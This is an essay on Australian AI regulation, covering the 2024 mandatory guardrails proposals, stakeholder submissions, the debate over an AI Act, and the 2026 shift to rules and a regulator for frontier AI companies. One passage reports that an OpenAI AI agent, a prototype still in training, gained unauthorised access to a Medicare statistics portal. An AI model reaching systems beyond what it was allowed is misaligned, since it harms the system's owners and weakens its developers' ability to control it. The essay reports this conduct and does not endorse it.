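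### Proof of compliance

Guardrail 8 required the developer and the employer to share information with each other. The developer would tell the employer what data the scanner learned from, what it does well and where it fails, while protecting trade secrets. The employer would report serious failures, such as hardly anyone over fifty reaching an interview, so that the developer could correct the scanner for all its customers.

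Guardrail 9 would have required records detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance, including test results, descriptions of data, and measures for human oversight. Regulators could have asked to see them. The guardrail would also have required any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government.

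This would have given the government some warning of powerful new models, but the department set no computing threshold for the duty. Without one, a developer would have had to judge before or during training whether dangerous capabilities might emerge, which developers can't reliably do. The department also didn't explain how the duty would apply to a company training a model overseas.

Under guardrail 10, an organisation would complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market, and repeat it periodically and after any change that significantly affected compliance. It would then receive a certificate that it could show to the public. The department left open whether developers would assess their own systems or whether outside auditors or government bodies would do it.

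The AIIA opposed compulsory outside audits because AI auditors had no agreed professional standards and no body to enforce them. Farthing and colleagues agreed that Australia lacked experienced auditors, but rejected relying on self-assessment alone. They suggested that outside auditors assess most high-risk systems and that a regulator assess the most dangerous. The shortage was a good reason to phase in audits, but not to rule them out permanently. The department had phasing in mind when it distinguished short-term from long-term options.

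New York City had already required audits of hiring software under a 2021 law. Farthing and colleagues cited studies in which companies avoided the requirements or did not publish audits with poor results. Independent audits do little good if companies can hide the findings, and guardrail 10 would have let organisations advertise a certificate without publishing the assessment behind it.

The department did not propose any penalties. It left enforcement and liability to depend on which legal route the government chose.

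### Small firms

Ai Group warned that small and medium businesses might have to hire compliance staff or consultants, which would take money from research and expansion. It asked for grants, templates, simpler reporting and a phased start. The AIIA wanted regulatory sandboxes, where small firms could test products in real conditions before meeting every requirement. The department suggested letting small firms keep less detailed records, as the EU does.

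Farthing and colleagues supported practical help for small and medium firms but were wary of exempting them. These firms make up about 95 per cent of Australian businesses, and many are already exempt from the Privacy Act, which leaves millions of people without protection. Most of the firms' everyday uses of AI, such as data entry and automated marketing, would probably not have been high-risk anyway.

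The division of duties in Attachment E would also have limited the cost for a small employer that bought a CV scanner, but not for a start-up that built one. Help with paperwork would have been useful to the start-up, but excusing it from testing would have been harder to justify, because a company with ten employees can sell a scanner to employers that receive thousands of applications.

### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

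Businesses could start on nearly all of the proposed mandatory guardrails immediately by following the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which was open to any organisation using AI, whatever the risk. Its first nine guardrails closely matched the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth replaced conformity assessment with a commitment to engage with the people a system affects, paying attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. An employer following it might have consulted disability groups before buying an AI system.

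The proposals paper called this kind of engagement critical but did not make it a separate guardrail. Farthing and colleagues wanted it to be compulsory for government agencies and asked the government to consider requiring it of companies, despite the time and money it would take.

The department wrote the standard mainly for deployers, which make up most Australian businesses using AI and most needed advice. It planned to add more technical guidance for developers in the next version. In the meantime, the standard had some influence over developers because employers could use its procurement advice to write the guardrails into supplier contracts. Its worked examples included a chatbot and a system for detecting warehouse accidents.

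The standard let businesses prepare for legislation. The department told them that the standard set expectations for what a future law might look like, and the text used the word "must" throughout, although compliance was voluntary. Businesses that kept good records and test results would have found a later conformity assessment easier.

On 21 October 2025 the government published a simpler successor, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), with six practices instead of ten guardrails. The practices include deciding who is accountable, managing risks, sharing essential information, and testing and monitoring. The new guidance also covers developers, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had promised. The department explained that industry had asked for clearer and more practical advice.

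The shorter guidance probably suited small firms better, but it no longer matched the proposed law as closely. Within weeks the government dropped the mandatory guardrails too. Companies that had adopted the standard early still had better records and tests, but they didn't get the head start on binding rules that the government had offered.

### Three legal routes

The first option in the proposals paper was to add the guardrails to existing laws, one sector at a time. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, the government could learn as it went, and a company working in a single sector would face little duplication. The department listed more drawbacks than advantages. Regulators might define AI differently or give it low priority, and a company working in several sectors could face several sets of rules. Duties could apply before sale only where existing law already allowed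 them, as it does for medical products.

Under option 2, Parliament would pass a framework law containing one definition of high-risk AI and one set of guardrails. These would have no force until other laws referred to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with the powers and penalties they already have. The government could update the definitions in one place, and companies would find it harder to exploit differences between laws. But the gaps in the other laws would remain, and several departments would have to coordinate their amendments.

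Option 3 was a single AI Act, enforceable in its own right, with an independent regulator that could be a new body or an existing one with a larger role. The Act would apply directly to developers and make enforcement consistent across the economy. The department expected the Act to take time and money to set up, and saw a risk that it would overlap with other laws. The department proposed to follow Canada's bill by exempting areas, such as medical devices, where existing rules were as strong.

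The department observed that many Australian laws place duties on businesses that use AI but not on those that develop it. If the government had added the guardrails only to such laws, under option 1 or option 2, an employer using the CV scanner might have had to oversee it while its developer remained free to sell it untested. The guardrails assign most of the work to the developer before release, so option 3 suited them best. The department acknowledged that option 1 might need elements of the other two to introduce duties before sale across the economy.

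Farthing and colleagues also argued against relying on foreign laws. Meta had confirmed to the Australian Parliament that it let Europeans opt out of having their personal data used to train its generative AI models, but had not offered Australians the same choice because no law required it.

### Divisions over an AI Act

Husic received 300 submissions and said they showed overwhelming support for action on high-risk AI but division over the method (Swan, 2024, *Time-Consuming and Costly*). The media and arts union's *Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (MEAA, 2024) supported an AI Act, called for a well-funded independent regulator and warned of job losses in creative work. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also recommended an Act, listed as option 3. The Australian Human Rights Commission preferred an Act for consistency, and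 Per Capita wanted an AI Commissioner to run it. The communications consumer body's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (ACCAN, 2024) supported an Act as a baseline to which the government could add rules for particular sectors.

Victorian unions wanted more than the guardrails offered. The Victorian Trades Hall Council's *Victorian Unions' Response to the Proposed Mandatory Guardrails for AI* called for a national AI authority, workplace risk assessments, union oversight of AI systems and penalties for employers that misuse them. Ai Group, by contrast, favoured a mixture of options 1 and 2, with separate treatment for workplace relations, which it considered too heavily regulated already. Under that approach, AI used to scan CVs might have faced different rules from AI used to scan loan applications.

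The AIIA supported a narrow version of option 2, with the detail left to technical standards. It feared that an AI Act would override existing laws, such as those on privacy. The department's exemptions partly addressed that concern, since sector laws would take precedence wherever they were at least as strict. The Law Council of Australia thought guardrails could be effective but considered a comprehensive Act premature.

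Opposition to a standalone Act was strong in finance, where regulators already supervise companies closely. Swan reported that the four biggest banks opposed one. AFMA, the financial markets association, wanted existing regulations to remain the main restraint on AI in its industry. ASIC, the corporate regulator, preferred options 1 and 2 because they would make it clear which regulator was responsible for what. But its *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) acknowledged that an AI Act might regulate the supply chain more efficiently. This matters because the developer of a CV scanner, unlike a bank, may not have a regulator that could enforce the guardrails against it.

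The Tech Council, whose members include Atlassian and Canva, argued that a new regulator would be slow and expensive to create and would isolate expertise in one agency. The department expected a central body to build up knowledge and share it with other regulators. Either could happen, depending on whether the new body had the staff and the duty to help the others.

Farthing and colleagues thought that option 2 or option 3 could work if Parliament drafted it carefully, and they focused on enforcement. They proposed requiring organisations to take reasonable steps to comply and letting a regulator order fixes or seek penalties. They had reservations about a new right to sue for any breach, because people could then sue without having suffered harm. Under their plan, a person who already had a legal claim could add the breach to it.

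They also proposed that the law presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for it. A rejected applicant with a discrimination claim could then have sued the employer and pointed to its failure to monitor the scanner. If the developer's design was at fault, the employer would have had to prove it, so the applicant would not have needed to work out which company was to blame.

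## From the dropped guardrails to the AI regulator announced in 2026

In November 2024, two months after Husic released the proposals paper, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence backed the most ambitious of the paper's three legal options. The Senate had set up the committee in March, with Labor senator Tony Sheldon as chair. The committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) first recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI for the whole economy, in line with option 3. Its second recommendation was to define high-risk AI by principles and add a non-exhaustive list of uses, roughly as most submissions to Husic's department had wanted.

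The third recommendation was harder to reconcile with the other two because the committee wanted a list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose models, such as large language models, which are not uses. Listing them would have made every such model high-risk, including the small ones that industry groups had asked the department to leave out. The committee made 13 recommendations in all, and according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, it also wanted developers to license and pay for copyrighted training data.

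Labor's senators on the committee endorsed an AI Act before their ministers had decided whether they wanted one. The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they accepted that governing AI was among the century's greatest policy challenges, but wanted a framework that protected security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offered.

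The Senate expects governments to respond to committee reports within three months. This response took sixteen months, and by then both the minister and the policy had changed.

### How the government dropped the guardrails

Labor easily won the election of 3 May 2025, but Husic lost his place in the ministry within days because his faction, the New South Wales Right, had to give up a post. Labor's factions divide ministerial posts in proportion to their numbers. Husic blamed Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and called him a factional assassin. His removal took the guardrails' main advocate out of cabinet, although the dispute had nothing to do with AI.

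Tim Ayres became minister for industry, innovation and science, and Andrew Charlton became assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. They inherited a proposal with no draft bill or agreed legal route.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which had already criticised the guardrails in its 2024 submission, advised the government to pause them until regulators had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. It said the government should then use the guardrails only for harms that neither existing laws nor new technology-neutral ones could deal with. The commission estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and worried that heavy rules would put some of that at risk.

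The government had already concluded in January 2024 that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm, though it is sensible to look for gaps before filling them. The commission set such a demanding test that a pause could easily become permanent, because someone can nearly always propose one more amendment to a general law.

The government also scrapped the permanent AI Advisory Body it had promised in 2024, after spending money on the selection process for its members. That left no standing panel of outside experts to argue for the guardrails or recommend a replacement.

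The first new institution was the AI Safety Institute, which Ayres and Charlton announced in November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. It received $29.9 million to evaluate the capabilities of new AI systems, share information and support action on risks. It would also help ensure that AI companies obeyed Australian law and advise where laws needed updating, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*. But the institute was part of the industry department and was not backed by legislation, so it needed a company's cooperation to study its model before release.

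The National AI Plan followed in December 2025. Under it, the government would rely on existing laws and regulators and support AI investment and adoption. It would not legislate the guardrails or an AI Act.

### Whether existing laws were enough

Ayres and Charlton argued that existing laws were sufficient, and for many harms they had a good case. If an employer's CV scanner rejects people because of their age, discrimination law applies to the employer just as it would if a recruiter had made the choice, so a second law forbidding the same conduct would add paperwork but no further protection.

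Their case was weaker when applied to the scanner's developer, which many existing laws do not bind. Discrimination law also gives applicants a remedy only after they are rejected, and only if they learn enough to complain. The guardrails were meant to make someone test the scanner before any applicant was rejected.

The government expected to change several laws. A July 2026 list of AI safety priorities from the Attorney-General's Department included a legislated digital duty of care for AI companies, a second round of privacy reform and a review of consumer law that would consider pricing based on surveillance of shoppers. A forum of government, employers and unions would handle AI safety at work. This approach is close to option 1 in the proposals paper, and it has the drawback the department predicted for that option, which is that ministers move at different speeds. One priority was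 to legislate, another to consult and a third to examine options.

The ministers also argued that because AI is used in every sector, no single law could suit them all. In its April response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology. This is an odd comparison to use against dedicated rules, because electricity has them. Australian states have electricity safety laws that set standards for wiring and appliances and require electricians to hold licences, whether the work is in a hospital, a factory or a home. Hospitals must also follow further rules. Some duties, such as testing a product and keeping records, can be the same in every sector even if the acceptable level of risk differs.

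Another objection was that an act written in 2026 would soon be out of date. This is a serious problem for a law that names particular techniques or sets a fixed computing threshold, as the EU had found, but less so for the guardrails, which left most of the detail to technical standards. Parliament could also have let a minister or regulator update the definitions.

Husic first called publicly for an AI Act in June 2025, three weeks after he left the ministry. "I reckon we should have at least our own AI Act," he told the Australian Financial Review's AI Summit, though he doubted that it would happen before the next election. InnovationAus reported that he wanted an Act to give the public confidence, and that he blamed "hard heads" in the Treasury for limiting the country's technology development. It also noted that his own two-year consultation had produced nothing enforceable. As a minister,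 Husic had been bound by cabinet's decisions and could not announce a preferred option alone. That explains why he did not state a preference, but not why eight months passed between the proposals paper and his departure without a decision.

Husic argued for an Act as he had in office, saying that people won't use what they don't trust. Charlton came to make a similar argument about regulation and opportunity, telling Middleton (2026) in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, "You have to do both together, or you will achieve neither." By then the two men disagreed mainly about whether trust required a law specific to AI, and neither had good evidence on that point.

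In February 2026 Husic proposed that the government approve foreign investment in AI only if Australians got access to the technology in return. The government had some bargaining power, because AI companies wanted Australian land and electricity for data centres. But access would not ensure safety, because a company could give every Australian business its best model without having tested it properly. The condition also would not affect a company that sold its services from overseas and built nothing in Australia.

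On 14 July 2026, the day before Albanese was due to give a speech on AI, Husic told Sky News that giving large technology companies a social licence was "sadly doomed to failure", according to FBC News' *'Getting this right'* (2026). He said governments had tried self-regulation for a couple of decades and it had not worked. He had already said after Bletchley that no company would restrain itself while its competitors did not.

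That argument only partly defeats the ministers' position, because they were not proposing self-regulation for everyone. Employers and banks that use AI have to obey the law. But no Australian law required developers of powerful models to test them before release or to tell the government when something went wrong, so in practice companies regulated themselves on those matters.

### The change of course in 2026

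Albanese took charge of the policy in July. Middleton describes the pressures on him: state governments were competing for investment, technology companies were complaining of incoherence, and Labor, whose national conference was approaching, was divided between those who wanted to attract frontier companies with legal exemptions and those who wanted to shut the technology away.

On 15 July Albanese announced the Office of AI, within his own Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its job is to coordinate the design of new Australian standards for AI and of the laws to enforce them, according to the department's *Office of AI*. Computer Weekly reported Albanese as saying that the government had so far handled AI issue by issue and sector by sector, a fair description of the approach his ministers had been defending. He compared AI with civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the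 1990s. Both comparisons support a dedicated AI law better than a comparison with electricity does, because Parliament passed an air navigation act in 1920 and a gene technology act, with its own regulator, in 2000.

The first standards, however, covered the energy and water used by large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators, rather than the safety of models. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. The standards would legally require a company to pay for its data centre's power supply, but not to test the model running inside. Albanese also argued that clear rules would attract investors, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). Husic used to make much the same argument to business audiences.

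In September 2026 OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. The government ordered a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. On 10 November Albanese accepted them all and announced binding rules for frontier AI companies, with a new AI safety regulator to enforce them.

In accepting the review's recommendations, the government committed only to consider some measures. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the review asked it to consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The review also raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. Albanese went further on reporting by promising to make it compulsory, but he promised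 only to look at reforming criminal law.

The incident weakened the argument that existing laws were enough. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the access had broken any Australian law. A court might still have found an offence, but computer crime laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when a company's software does something that nobody at the company asked for. The incident was also the kind of harm the department had worried about in 2024 when it proposed a separate category for general-purpose models. However, it is not evidence of whether discrimination law can deal with a biased CV scanner.

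*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists the six duties that make up the new rules. A frontier company would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, and report incidents to the government. It would also have to allow independent evaluation of its models, publish a safety and security framework, and adapt as standards change. This last duty is a reasonable answer to the objection that an AI law would soon be obsolete.

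OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. The Australian Council of Trade Unions also supported the announcement in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*.

Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia a "first mover". The EU's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and include evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A company that already complies in Europe should find many of Australia's planned duties familiar.

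### The 2024 and 2026 proposals compared

The two proposals share some duties, such as managing risk and testing models, but they apply them to different companies.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Rules announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Who tests | The developer; the role of outside assessors was undecided | Independent evaluators, whom the government has not named |
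| Who learns of incidents | The developer, from the deployer | The government, from the frontier company |
| Who enforces | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal route | A new AI safety regulator |
| Penalties | None proposed | Financial penalties, with amounts undecided |

Most of the companies in Husic's usual examples would have no duties under the new rules. A small firm that builds a CV scanner is not a frontier company, and neither is the employer that buys the scanner. If the scanner runs on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage serious risks, but that duty is unlikely to include checking whether one employer's shortlist is fair to older applicants.

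A separate change will help such an applicant a little. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how they use substantially automated processes for decisions that significantly affect people (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). This is a weaker version of guardrail 6, because the applicant has to read the policy and many small businesses are exempt from the Act. The change also does not create the complaints process that guardrail 7 would have required.

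The government defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. This avoids a problem with the 2024 paper, which covered every general-purpose model. But the definition is relative, so a model could stop being frontier AI because a rival released a better one, even though it remained just as dangerous. The legislation will need a rule for older models, and probably the kind of threshold the department asked about in 2024.

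The new rules are stricter on testing because they would make outside evaluation compulsory. Marles made the government's case for this, telling reporters that there needed to be "independent assessment of AI models", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The value of that assessment depends largely on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and how much of the model they can examine. The AI Safety Institute could do some of the work, though $29.9 million is a small budget for testing every frontier company's models. The six duties do not state what happens when a model fails and, like the guardrails, include no express power to stop a release.

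The Straits Times reported that the model in the June incident was a prototype still in training. Guardrail 10 would have required an assessment before a system went on the market, which would have been too late. The 2026 duties fit the incident better because they cover security during development. They also give Australia leverage over companies that train their models abroad, which would have to comply to do business in Australia. A developer with no Australian business would be harder to reach.

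OpenAI's conduct led directly to the change in who is told about incidents. The company reported the June access three months late, in a message to a general government inbox that staff checked once a day. Reporting to the developer, as under guardrail 8, makes sense for an ordinary product defect, but it does not help a government agency when the developer's own model has entered the agency's website. The new duty would make the company tell the government quickly. The government has not said how quickly, or whether the deadline would run from the incident or from the company's discovery of it. If it runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models badly would have longer to report.

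The 2026 plan comes closest to the AI Act that Husic wanted on enforcement, because both include a regulator. The new regulator, however, would supervise a few very large companies rather than the whole economy, so the banks and employers that had feared another regulator in 2024 had little reason to object to this one.

Both houses of Parliament had meanwhile started another inquiry, setting up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). The committee made more than 40 recommendations in its November report. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, these include a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI, alongside the proposed regulator, and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI tools. The government has not yet responded.
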